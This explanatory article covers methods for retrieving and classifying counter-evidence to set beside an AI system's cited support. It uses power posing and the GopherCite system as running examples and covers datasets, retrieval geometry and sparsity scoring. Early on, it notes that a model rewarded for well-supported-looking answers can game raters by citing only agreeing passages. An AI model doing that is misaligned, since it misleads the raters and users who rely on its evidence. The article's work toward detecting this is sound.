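# Retrieving Contradicting Evidence to Show Alongside AI-Cited Support

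## Why supporting citations are not enough, and how a search for opposing evidence works

Counter-evidence retrieval means searching a collection of documents for passages that oppose a claim, usually so that a person can read them beside the passages that support it. Many language models now answer questions using documents that a search engine fetches (retrieval-augmented generation) and attach citations to their answers. A citation lets a reader check that a source contains the quoted words, but not whether other sources oppose the claim.

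Suppose someone asks an AI system whether standing in a confident pose changes body chemistry, and the system answers that power posing raises testosterone. It supports this by quoting the abstract of a psychology paper, *Power posing* (2010): "High-power posers experienced elevations in testosterone". The quotation is genuine and on topic, so a person checking the citation would approve it in seconds.

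That experiment had 42 participants. In 2015, another group of researchers ran a similar one with 200, kept the experimenter from knowing who held which pose, and found no significant effect on testosterone. Three more studies followed in 2017, and none reproduced the hormone result. The 2015 team changed some details (people held each pose for three minutes instead of one), so the evidence against the claim is not conclusive, but it is clearly stronger than the evidence for it. An AI system could leave all of this out even if every citation it gave were accurate.

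### Why raters see evidence at all

The person doing the checking is often a rater, someone who judges whether an AI system's answer is correct. Developers use these judgments to score and train models. Raters cannot answer many of the questions developers care about unaided, so they rely on the evidence they are given. If training rewards a model for answers that look well supported, the model can earn that reward by citing only the passages that agree with its answer.

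*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind from DeepMind. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to a language model, which wrote a short answer followed by a quotation. Software forced the quotation to match the page word for word. Raters compared pairs of answers, marking whether each was plausible, whether the quotation supported it, and which answer they preferred. A second model learned to predict those preferences, and the developers used its scores to choose among candidate answers and to train GopherCite further.

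Software checked whether a quotation was real, and raters judged whether it supported the answer, but neither check covered the pages that GopherCite had not quoted. Menick and colleagues acknowledged in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". In their best-known example, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer plausible and supported. If nobody has published a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow, GopherCite has nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer.

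Menick and colleagues also described the power-posing problem in general terms. A cited study can seem convincing to a reader who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate it. They suggested adding an adversarial agent that selects evidence against the claim. They took this idea from debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

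### Isolating the claim

A search for opposing evidence has four steps: isolate the claim, write queries, fetch candidate passages, then label each passage's stance and display the result. An error at any step affects what the reader sees.

Suppose the AI system's answer reads "It raises testosterone and makes people feel more powerful." This sentence makes two claims, and a search engine can't tell what "it" refers to. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split sentences into atomic claims (decomposition) and rewrite each one so that a reader can understand it alone (decontextualization). The example would become "Power posing raises testosterone" and "Power posing makes people feel more powerful". The 2015 team did find that high-power posers reported feeling more powerful, so their paper refutes the first claim but supports the second.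 A system that kept the sentence whole would have no correct label for it.

Most errors at this step are small changes of wording. If "can raise" becomes "raises", the search will look for evidence against a claim that isn't in the answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a prompt that guards against this, with instructions to preserve dates, quantities and attribution and not to add words such as "normally" or "always".

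Claims that attribute a finding to a study are awkward to check. "A 2010 study found that power posers had raised testosterone" is true whatever later replications found. A rater would still want to know about those replications, so the system has to choose between checking whether the study reported the finding and checking whether the finding is correct.

### Writing the queries

Searching for the claim itself may only bring back more pages that repeat it. A system can also search for the claim's negation, or add words that people use when they dispute a claim. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system for protecting long AI-written answers from misinformation in their sources, appends "myth false controversy dispute correction retraction" to the claim and runs its usual search. This list is useful because it requires no knowledge of the topic. But it omits phrases such as "no significant effect" and "did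 not replicate", which researchers tend to use when they look for an effect and fail to find it. Loaded terms such as "myth" can also bring back pages about unrelated myths.

Deep research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches in sequence and then write a cited report, face a further problem. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that what such an agent finds first affects what it looks for next. If the first useful document supports the claim, the agent may keep searching along the same lines, read mostly agreeing pages and finish without finding any counter-evidence. The report may still be faithful to everything the agent read.

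They measure the gap by fixing a pool of documents in advance, scoring each from −1 to 1 according to the side it favours, and comparing the average over the pool with the average over the documents the agent opened. If the pool contains the 2010 paper and the four failed replications, all scored at full strength, its average on the testosterone claim is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. For an agent that opened only the 2010 paper, the average would be +1. Equal weighting is a convention here, and a large, careful study arguably deserves more weight than a small one.

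### Fetching candidate passages

Lexical retrieval scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The standard formula is BM25. For the query "power posing testosterone", a passage containing only "testosterone" scores higher than one containing only "power". A passage that uses "expansive postures" and "hormone levels" instead of the query's words scores zero, though it may be what the rater needs.

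Dense retrieval turns the query and every passage into vectors (long lists of numbers) and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can therefore match "expansive postures" with "power posing," even though the phrases share no words. "Testosterone rose" and "testosterone did not rise" also share a topic, but that doesn't guarantee that the search will return the second.

A reranker is a slower model that processes the query together with each candidate passage and reorders the results of a faster first search. It might rank a paragraph of saliva measurements above a magazine column on job interviews. It can only reorder the passages it receives, so it cannot recover a replication that the first search missed.

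Evidence can also be split across sentences. The annotation guidelines of Walden and colleagues give an example in which one sentence states that Bob is married to Mary and another states that Mary is a doctor. The two sentences support the claim that Bob has a doctor in his family only when combined, and a search that scores sentences one at a time can easily return just one of them.

Two measures of search quality recur throughout this literature. Recall at k is the share of the wanted evidence that appears in the first k results: if a collection holds five passages against a claim and the first ten results contain four of them, recall at 10 is 0.8. The measure nDCG@10 also takes account of order. In its common form, each document in the first ten earns its relevance grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank:

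$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} rel_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

When only one document is relevant, the score is 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks third and 0 if it ranks eleventh.

Both measures depend on what the testers counted as relevant. In one of their tests, Walden and colleagues graded sentences by the absolute value of their support scores, because they reasonably considered refuting evidence as important as supporting evidence. But when there are plenty of supporting sentences, a search can score perfectly under that scheme without returning any refuting ones. A good retrieval score shows how well a search finds counter-evidence only if the testers marked the counter-evidence separately.

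### Labelling the passages and showing them

Stance classification labels a passage as supporting a claim, refuting it or not settling it. Many systems do this with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. For example, "Posing left testosterone unchanged" contradicts "Posing raised testosterone", while "Participants gave two saliva samples" is neutral to it.

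Contradiction is a narrower idea than counter-evidence. Walden and colleagues told their annotators that sentences refute a claim if, supposing they were true, they would give "greater reason to believe" that the claim is false. The 2015 replication easily meets this definition. It does not strictly contradict the claim, because a real effect might be too small to detect with 200 people, or might occur only with the shorter pose. A strict NLI model could therefore label it neutral and drop it.

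A loose model makes the opposite error and treats compatible evidence as a contradiction. In another example from the same guidelines, evidence that the president ate at a restaurant on a Friday does not refute the claim that he ate there on a Tuesday.

The search also has to account for whether the claim itself is negative. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting skeptical evidence, which specifies that a result showing X working well counts against the claim "X is unreliable", while a report of X failing does not. A classifier that relied on negative tone would mislabel both. The search must also take hedges into account, since only evidence that a method loses often, rather than sometimes, counts against the claim that it is "usually best".

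Some claims don't fit neatly under "support" or "refute." *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a paper on how language models judge evidence, uses a separate "conflicting" verdict for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression. One example is a claim that a statistic is at an all-time low. The evidence confirms the figure, but the claim leaves out the seasonal context. If the only labels are "support" and "refute," the confirming passage goes into the "for" column, and the rater doesn't learn about the omission.

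The opposite risk is that a model told to find opposing evidence will report some even when none exists. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* assigns one role, the Challenger, to look for counter-evidence and missing qualifiers, but adds "Never manufacture an opposing position." The skeptical prompt in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* likewise describes an empty set of counters as a common and correct outcome. These instructions are sensible, but models may not follow them.

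*Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents an interface for cited AI answers that marks passages "support" or "contradict" and attaches a short explanation to each. Its prompt excludes ambiguous or weak evidence, which keeps the display readable but loses tentative counter-evidence. A layout with one quotation in each column can also mislead by making the evidence look evenly balanced. A rater who sees the 2010 and 2015 findings side by side needs the sample sizes to know that it isn't.

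### What an empty "against" column means

When the counter-evidence column is empty, readers can't tell from the screen whether the collection holds none, the search missed it, or the search found it and the classifier mislabelled it.

A search for opposing evidence can work correctly and still find nothing against a weak claim. In 2012, it could not have found any of the four failed replications of the testosterone claim, because none of them existed yet, but the claim was no better founded then than it is today. The Red Bull answer raises a similar problem, since a claim can be so plainly false that nobody writes a rebuttal.

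Failed replications of power posing now exist, so an empty column of opposing evidence would suggest a fault in the system. The search may have missed a passage because the query used "power posing" and the passage used "expansive postures". Or the search may have found the passage, but the classifier labeled it as support because of the sentence about feelings of power. This second error is worse than a miss, because the rater now sees the failed replication as a second confirmation.

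The better the search, the more an empty column should reassure a rater. Menick and colleagues proposed that a negative claim such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher" could count as supported if an adversary fails to produce evidence to the contrary. That works if the adversary is competent. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the collection contains counter-evidence, and that the system never puts a harmless passage in the column by mistake. If the system finds and correctly labels existing counter-evidence 90% of the time, an empty column lowers the chance that some exists from 50% to about 9%. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the chance is still about 41%. The 50% starting figure is a guess, and professional fact-checks can help estimate how often counter-evidence really exists.

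An interface could list the passages it retrieved but left out, so that a patient rater could catch any that were mislabelled, but it can't show passages the search never retrieved. Finding those requires test collections in which people have already marked the counter-evidence by hand.

Two empirical questions remain. Does the search find real counter-evidence when the sources contain it? And do people judge claims more accurately after seeing it, or just become less sure of everything, including true claims?

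## Tests on labelled claims: can a classifier tell support from refutation?

Researchers test a stance classifier by running it on claims and passages that people have already labelled and counting how often its labels match theirs. On some of these tests, the best recent classifiers match about 98% of the time. But the testers supply the right passage for each claim, whereas a search for counter-evidence returns mostly passages that don't oppose the claim. Even a classifier with an excellent score can therefore put many passages in the "against" column that don't belong there.

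### From two texts to three probabilities

A stance classifier takes the claim and the passage together, as one string of text with a separator between them. This lets it compare the words of one with the words of the other, which dense retrieval can't do. The classifier produces a raw score for each of three labels: "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2026), in *Ev2R*, a method for grading the evidence that fact-checking systems retrieve, use it in this form, where $z_y$ is the raw score for label $y$:

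$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

A classifier might compare the claim "Power posing raises testosterone" with the passage "We found no significant effect of posture on testosterone" and produce raw scores of 0.5 for "supports", 2.5 for "refutes" and 1.5 for "not enough information" (invented numbers, but typical in size). Their exponentials are 1.65, 12.18 and 4.48, which sum to 18.31. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 9% for "supports", 67% for "refutes" and 24% for "not enough information". Software that picks the most likely label would put the passage in the "against" column, but would drop it if 80% confidence were required.

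The 67% is the classifier's confidence in its label and depends little on the quality of the study. A replication with 200 participants and one with 20 would get about the same score if their abstracts used the same words.

Developers train such a classifier on labelled pairs, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the labels people chose. A general-purpose language model can also classify pairs when prompted, usually by just writing out a label. The evidence that either approach works comes from labelled datasets, so it matters how people built them.

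### Where the false claims come from

A dataset needs claims that some passage refutes, and these are harder to collect than claims that some passage supports. Several of the best-known datasets therefore have people write false claims.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is the largest early set of labelled claims, with 185,445. Annotators extracted simple claims from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, then altered them by paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing. Annotators then labelled each claim without seeing the sentence it came from, and marked the Wikipedia sentences that supported or refuted it.

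People asked to falsify a sentence tend to add "not". Thorne and colleagues noticed this during trials and changed their interface to discourage it, but people kept doing it. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) describes a 2019 finding that negation in a FEVER claim strongly predicts the label "refuted". A system given only the claim can do as well as one that is also given the evidence. In a search for counter-evidence, the claim stays the same and the passages vary, so a classifier that relies only on the claim's wording would give every passage the same label.

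SciFact is a dataset of 1,409 scientific claims, which a system has to check against a collection of 5,183 research abstracts. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, started from sentences in which one scientific article cites another, so the topics and phrasing come from real science. Scientists mostly cite papers for findings that the papers report, so this produced almost no refuted claims. To add refuted claims, an expert in language processing wrote negations of existing ones, avoiding giveaways such as "not". This precaution seems to have worked, because a model given only the claim chose the right label 44.5% of the time, barely better than always answering "supports", while the same model reached 75.7% with the evidence. However, a finding negated by an annotator differs from a claim that scientists believed until later work overturned it, as happened with power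 posing.

Other datasets have used cruder methods to create refuted claims. *MultiVerS* (2021), a paper on a scientific claim checker, describes one that used automatic word replacement and another that swapped "increase" and "decrease" in a template.

VitaminC changes the passage instead. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected over 100,000 Wikipedia edits that altered a fact. Where they could, annotators wrote claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other refutes. One article stated that spayed animals tend to gain weight, until an editor changed the sentence to call this a superstition. The old version supports "Spayed animals gain weight" and the new version refutes it. The claim is identical in both cases, so its wording can't give the answer away. (About a third of the dataset uses invented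 edits to FEVER evidence, which broadens the topics but makes them less natural.)

Schuster and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of such contrasts and kept it in the rest, even though the evidence had changed. Adding VitaminC examples to the training data raised the share of changed verdicts to 86%. This test comes closest of all these to what a counter-evidence search needs.

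The remaining datasets use natural claims. AVeriTeC pairs claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined with web evidence written as questions and answers, and it adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". Climate-FEVER pairs claims about the climate with Wikipedia evidence and gives each claim one overall verdict. HealthVer pairs health claims with scientific evidence, which often settles only part of a claim. A few HealthVer claims had supporting and refuting evidence in the same abstract, which a rater would want to see, but *MultiVerS* removed those claims before testing because its task allowed only one label per abstract.

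### Accuracy when the right passage is supplied

In 2018, the best classifier that Thorne and colleagues tried on FEVER got 88% of labels right when it was given the correct sentences. In 2020, the best SciFact classifier got about 82%, though both figures are now out of date.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested current models on claims that depend on a number, using 11,887 examples from VitaminC in which a real Wikipedia edit had changed a figure. Without special training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the right label 91% of the time and got both versions of a sentence right in 84% of pairs. After training on VitaminC, it reached 98.1% on single examples and 96.6% on pairs.

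Before training on VitaminC, the model accepted a refuting passage as support in 8.4% of pairs and rejected a supporting passage in 8.8%. Training cut the error on refuting passages to 2.5%.

The kind of training matters a great deal, and written-to-order claims again cause trouble. Aarnes and Setty trained another copy of the model on claims whose numbers they had edited, with the evidence unchanged. That copy scored about 98% on edited claims, but on VitaminC it took refuting passages for support in 31.5% of pairs, far worse than with no training. For instance, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". The model had apparently learned to check whether two numbers are close, which is enough to catch a clumsy edit but not a figure that falls just short of the claim. Training on both kinds of example fixed the problem.

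Aarnes and Setty also tested larger commercial models on QuanTemp, a set of real-world claims containing numbers. Judged by the dataset's labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro correctly classified 95% of the false claims but only 78% of the true ones. In a two-column display, mistaking true claims for false ones would put confirming passages under "against". The test allowed only "true" and "false", though, so the model had no neutral label to use when the evidence was thin.

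GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy was 74.0% on true claims whose number had been changed to make them false. This average is misleading because it includes claims whose number was hidden behind # symbols, and the model was right on only 17% of those. Counting them as false is debatable, since the evidence doesn't contradict them. Without them, the average would be roughly 87%. The model was right on 93% of claims whose number was replaced with a wrong range, and on 90% of those given a random number.

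Accuracy figures can also leave out questions that a model failed to answer. On numerical claims from AVeriTeC, including edited versions, the untrained Qwen3-8B was right in 95% of the verdicts that software could read. It gave no readable verdict in 281 of 750 cases, and counting those as errors lowers its accuracy to about 60%.

### What three labels leave out

FEVER's guidelines prohibited cautious wording in claims, such as "might be" or "it is reported that". A classifier trained on FEVER is therefore trained on few hedged claims, although a careful AI system would write "power posing may raise testosterone". A failed replication is strong evidence against "power posing raises testosterone" but weak evidence against the hedged version, and a single "refutes" label can't record that difference.

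Scientific passages also depend on context that a short extract loses. One SciFact claim is that low saturated fat diets harm infant development. In the refuting sentence, children in the "intervention group" developed at least as well as the control group. The sentence omits the fact that the intervention was a low-fat diet, and the 2020 system got the case wrong. More of the abstract would supply the missing fact, but in the same study a model given whole abstracts did worse than one given selected sentences.

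A claim and its evidence often cover different populations. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) extended SciFact to 500,000 abstracts. Its annotators compared the scope of claim and evidence in 206 cases and found a mismatch in 44%. In a typical mismatch, the claim is that teaching hospitals provide better care, but the evidence covers only women with gynaecological cancer. Among claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 20% had both supporting and refuting evidence, often because of such mismatches. For example, alcohol may raise the overall risk of cancer but lower the risk of thyroid cancer. The annotators rewrote each mismatched claim to fit its evidence, and a display could do the same. For a claim that alcohol lowers cancer risk, a rater would learn far more from "refuted for cancer in general, supported for thyroid cancer" than from two separate labels.

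Outdated evidence causes a similar problem. VitaminC includes two versions of a sentence about Toyota's Prius, one giving total sales of 4.7 million and a later one giving 5.264 million. The earlier version refutes the claim that Prius sold more than 5 million units, and training rewards a classifier for labelling it that way. A rater checking that claim today would see an outdated page presented as counter-evidence.

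Annotators also have to decide how much background knowledge to use. Thorne and colleagues told FEVER's annotators to answer "not enough information" when judging whether "Shakira is a Colombian singer" refutes "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. The rule makes labels more consistent, but it excludes much of what a fact-checker would find useful. *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking* (Sriram, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from AVeriTeC, a claim that Donald Trump's COVID-19 treatment came from the use of fetal tissue. The helpful passage never mentions fetal tissue, but explains that the manufacturer found the antibodies using genetically modified mice and human sources. This gives some reason to doubt the claim, yet a classifier that follows FEVER's rule should label the passage "not enough information".

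Labelling involves many judgment calls, so annotators disagree. Their agreement was 0.68 for FEVER and 0.75 for SciFact, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Walden and colleagues asked annotators for a finer judgment, how much the evidence supports a Wikipedia claim, and agreement on a comparable scale was only 0.54. A classifier that matches 98% of the recorded labels is impressive on numerical claims, but the same score would be suspicious on hedged findings or partial refutations, because a second annotator wouldn't match those labels that well.

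### When few of the passages oppose the claim

Suppose a search fetches 1,000 passages and 2% of them, or 20, refute the claim. The classifier catches 90% of these, which is 18. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. The "against" column therefore holds 67 passages, of which 18 belong there:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

Nearly three in four flagged passages are false alarms, even though the classifier labels about 95% of all passages correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would be correct on about 98%, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Critics of these datasets think that even false claims often have no counter-evidence. For any claim without counter-evidence, the classifier would flag 50 passages, all of them false alarms.

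A developer can require more confidence before flagging a passage, or use a reranker to discard weak candidates first. The table shows possible results, again with invented error rates. The reranker in the last two rows keeps 200 of the 1,000 passages, including 18 of the 20 that refute the claim.

| Setting | Refuting passages shown, of 20 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
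| Classifier alone (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Stricter threshold (70%, 1%) | 14 | 10 | 59% |
| Stricter still (50%, 0.2%) | 10 | 2 | 84% |
| Reranker, same classifier error rates | 16 | 9 | 64% |
| Reranker that removes none of the false alarms | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The last row is a pessimistic case, but the problem behind it is real. A reranker discards plainly off-topic passages, which a decent classifier rarely flags anyway. The classifier's mistakes come from passages about the right subject, such as a study of posture and confidence that never measured testosterone, and a good reranker keeps those. Applying a classifier's error rate on random passages to reranked ones will therefore understate how many passages in the column are wrongly flagged.

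Rerankers do help in other ways. Walden and colleagues used one to reorder the top ten sentences from a lexical search, for claims in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, and nDCG for the top five rose from 0.50 to 0.61. Recall in the top ten stayed at 0.66 because the reranker only reordered those ten sentences. Sriram and colleagues trained a model to rank web pages by whether they help to answer questions about a claim, which improved verdict accuracy on AVeriTeC by 6%. They also note that this ranking stage often loses good documents that the web search had found. Their training rewards helpful passages whether they support or refute the claim, so it doesn't specifically keep refuting passages from being dropped.

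A stricter threshold misses more refuting evidence. The one in the third row of the table excludes half the refuting passages. That may not matter for a claim with 20 of them, since ten are plenty for a rater, but if a claim has only one, the column would be empty half the time. Under certain assumptions, conformal methods can choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a stated level, but they can't remove the trade-off between missing refuting passages and wrongly including others.

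SciFact-Open shows the same trade-off in working systems. Wadden and colleagues ran four claim checkers on 279 claims, fetching 50 abstracts for each claim from the collection of 500,000. Annotators then examined each checker's 250 highest-confidence pairs of claim and abstract, a total of 732 after removing duplicates. Only 34% contained evidence for or against the claim. The 2% in the calculation above is also plausible, since about 3% of all the fetched pairs turned out to contain evidence on either side, counting the evidence already known from SciFact, though the annotators will have missed some.

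One of the checkers, VerT5erini, was trained without extra irrelevant abstracts. It found 67% of the known evidence, but only 25% of what it flagged was correct. MultiVerS was trained on 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, and 74% of its flags were correct, but it found only 41% of the evidence. On the original collection of about 5,000 abstracts, the two had found similar shares of the evidence, 73% and 71%. When MultiVerS was trained with half as many irrelevant abstracts and no change in design, 50% of its flags were correct and it found 53% of the evidence. This suggests the training mix caused much of the difference. Newer models would probably do better on both measures, but their developers still have to choose how many irrelevant passages to train on.

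Another option is to show only passages that several classifiers flag. In SciFact-Open, requiring at least two of the four classifiers to agree would have raised the share of flagged pairs containing evidence from 34% to 48%. It would also have discarded 154 of the 251 new pieces of evidence, which only one classifier had found.

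## Mathematical arguments: why similarity misses contradiction, and what can be guaranteed

A stance classifier can only label passages that a search has fetched, and a dense search fetches the passages whose vectors lie closest to the query's. This works well for supporting evidence but badly for counter-evidence, because a passage that denies a claim is about the same thing as one that repeats it, so both have vectors close to the claim's.

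### Closeness and contradiction

Dense retrievers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

"Power posing raises testosterone" (A) and "Confident poses increase testosterone" (B) agree, but "Power posing leaves testosterone unchanged" (C) contradicts both. *SPARSECL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on searching for contradictions, argues that cosine similarity can't represent this pattern because it is transitive, which means that if A is similar to C and C is similar to B, then A must be similar to B. A model that placed every claim next to its contradictions would therefore also place it next to its paraphrases, and a search for passages that contradict A would return B.

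This is only approximately true. Angles obey the triangle inequality:

$$\angle(A,B) \le \angle(A,C) + \angle(C,B)$$

The guarantee that A and B are similar to each other is strong only when both are very similar to C. If each has a cosine of 0.9 with C, each is about 26° from it, so A and B are at most 52° apart and their cosine is at least 0.62. That minimum rises to 0.96 if both cosines with C are 0.99, but falls to −0.28 if both are 0.6, in which case A and B could point in unrelated or even somewhat opposing directions.

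The inequality also allows a model to place C midway between A and B, where it would be the nearest neighbour of both, but this effect is more limited in larger collections. If a collection holds n passages on each side of a claim, the average squared distance between passages on the same side is at most n/(n − 1) times the average between passages on opposite sides. This limit is 1.5 for three passages a side, but only 1.01 for a hundred. So for a much-debated claim, opposing passages can't be noticeably closer to each other, on average, than agreeing ones.

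A system can avoid this problem by giving the query a different vector from the claim's. Some embedding models (models that turn text into vectors) accept an instruction before the query, and *LightRetriever* (2025) lists the instruction "Given a claim, find documents that refute the claim". Ideally, the instruction would reverse whatever part of the vector records which side a text takes and leave the topic unchanged. This is geometrically possible, and ordinary cosine similarity would then find contradictions.

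In practice, the instruction has little effect on existing models. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested several models on retrieving arguments that support or attack a claim. Of the arguments returned by the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Deleting words such as "attacking" from the instruction hardly changed the similarity scores. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that dense retrievers were near chance at telling a passage from an edited copy that contradicts it.

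### A score for contradictions

Xu and colleagues kept cosine similarity but added a second score that depends on how two vectors differ. They started from an idealised space in which each coordinate stands for one meaning. In that space, a claim and its contradiction would match on almost every coordinate, such as those for the pose, the hormone and the people tested, and differ sharply on one or two.

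To detect this, they used Hoyer sparsity, which is high when a few coordinates account for most of a difference. For two vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ with $d$ coordinates, it is

$$\text{Hoyer}(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \dfrac{\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert_1}{\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert_2}}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

The upper norm is the sum of the absolute differences, and the lower one is the ordinary length of the difference vector. With four coordinates, √d is 2. A difference of (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and a length of 1, so it scores (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. A difference of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a sum of 2 and a length of 1, so it scores (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0. Because both have the same length, a search that used only distance couldn't distinguish them.

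Unlike closeness, this score can fit the pattern of the three sentences. Xu and colleagues give an example in which A is (1, 0, 0, …), C is (0, 1, 0, …), and B is A with a tiny amount added to every coordinate after the second. In a space with hundreds of coordinates, the sparsity score is near 1 for C paired with either A or B, and near 0 for A paired with B.

Sparsity ignores the size of a difference, however. A difference of (0.01, 0, 0, 0) also scores 1, though it may mean nothing. The full score therefore includes ordinary similarity, which keeps the results on topic:

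$$F(p_1,p_2) = \cos\big(E(p_1),E(p_2)\big) + \alpha \cdot \text{Hoyer}\big(E_s(p_1),E_s(p_2)\big)$$

Here $E$ is a standard embedding model, $E_s$ is a second model trained to make contradictions sparse, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the developers tune on separate examples.

The second model is needed because ordinary embeddings are very different from the idealised space. With BGE, a small model, the median sparsity score was 0.21 for contradictions, paraphrases and random pairs alike. Xu and colleagues trained a copy of BGE on passages that each came with a contradiction and a paraphrase, rewarding a higher sparsity score for the contradiction than for the paraphrase or unrelated passages. After training, the median was 0.63 for contradictions, 0.28 for paraphrases and 0.21 for random pairs.

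Suppose a paraphrase has a cosine of 0.95 with the query and a contradiction has 0.85 (invented figures). Cosine alone ranks the paraphrase first. Adding those median sparsity scores, multiplied by the weight of 4.82 that Xu and colleagues used for this model, gives the paraphrase 0.95 + 4.82 × 0.28 = 2.30 and the contradiction 0.85 + 4.82 × 0.63 = 3.89, so the contradiction ranks first.

The calculation is also fast. Comparing a query with 100 passages took about 0.003 seconds, while a small reranker that processed the query and each passage together took 0.9 seconds. But to save time, the system first selects the closest passages by cosine (1,000, for example) and reorders only those, so it could still miss a failed replication that uses unfamiliar vocabulary.

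### Real debates and invented contradictions

Xu and colleagues tested the method on ArguAna, a collection of 6,753 pairs of arguments and counter-arguments from 1,069 debates on idebate.org. The system receives an argument and has to find its counter-argument in the whole collection. *Revisiting the Role of Similarity and Dissimilarity in Best Counter Argument Retrieval* (Shi, Cao and Nguyen, 2023) describes the target as an argument that addresses the same aspects from the opposite side. In the paper's example, one debater argues that a public smoking ban would be hard to enforce. The other replies that about 99% of premises in Scotland were following the law three months after a ban began.

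Each query has only one correct counter-argument, which makes the task hard. Shi and colleagues' best model, which learned similarity and dissimilarity together, ranked that counter-argument first 48.86% of the time.

To test contradictions about facts as well, Xu and colleagues made two more collections from the question-answering datasets MS MARCO and HotpotQA. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each selected passage, and these replaced the original. The system then received one paraphrase and had to find the three contradictions. The table gives nDCG@10 for GTE, the embedding model that did best.

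| Source of the cosine score | Score used | ArguAna | MS MARCO contradictions | HotpotQA contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE as released | Cosine | 0.725 | 0.603 | 0.597 |
| GTE as released | Cosine and sparsity | 0.797 | 0.953 | 0.977 |
| GTE fine-tuned for the task | Cosine | 0.778 | 0.651 | 0.597 |
| GTE fine-tuned for the task | Cosine and sparsity | 0.813 | 0.952 | 0.979 |

Adding sparsity to similarity that has not been fine-tuned raises the score by 0.072 on ArguAna and by 0.380 on HotpotQA. The ArguAna gain overstates the benefit of sparsity, because the sparsity model was trained on ArguAna's training examples and the released GTE model was not. Fine-tuning the cosine score on the same examples reduces sparsity's advantage to 0.035. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning the cosine score brings no improvement, so the gain there comes from the sparsity score.

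One reason for the contrast is that ordinary similarity already suits ArguAna. A debater who answers a point usually repeats it first, as the Scottish reply does, so the counter-argument is often the most similar text in the collection. Nothing else in a typical debate paraphrases the point. The GPT-4 collections contain two other paraphrases of every query, which push the contradictions down the ranking.

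The paraphrases don't push the contradictions far down, though. If a search leaves out the query itself and ranks the two other paraphrases first and the three contradictions next, its nDCG@10 is (0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39)/(1 + 0.63 + 0.50) = 0.62. The released GTE model scored about 0.60, so it may well have ranked most of the contradictions just below the paraphrases. A rater who read all ten results would then still have seen them.

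The order matters more when many pages repeat a claim, as they do for power posing. If there are ten or more close copies of a claim, the first ten results of a cosine search could all agree with it. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on versions of ArguAna in which GPT-4's paraphrases replaced the query arguments. A fine-tuned BGE model using cosine alone scored 0.471 with one paraphrase of an argument in the collection (counting the query itself), 0.303 with two and 0.228 with three. With sparsity added, it scored 0.619, 0.618 and 0.615. This is the paper's most persuasive result because people wrote the counter-arguments the system had to find, although GPT-4 wrote the queries and the distracting paraphrases.

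Contradictions written by GPT-4 are also easier to detect than real ones. GPT-4 was prompted to change the facts of a paragraph while keeping its length, style and format. For example, a sentence about ice hockey became one about a non-contact sport played on grass with a leather ball. The result follows the original clause by clause and changes a few facts, which is close to the sparse difference the method assumes. A real replication of the power-posing experiment has its own participants, procedure and vocabulary, so it differs from the original in many ways unrelated to disagreement. GPT-4 also wrote the training examples, so the system could learn GPT-4's writing patterns.

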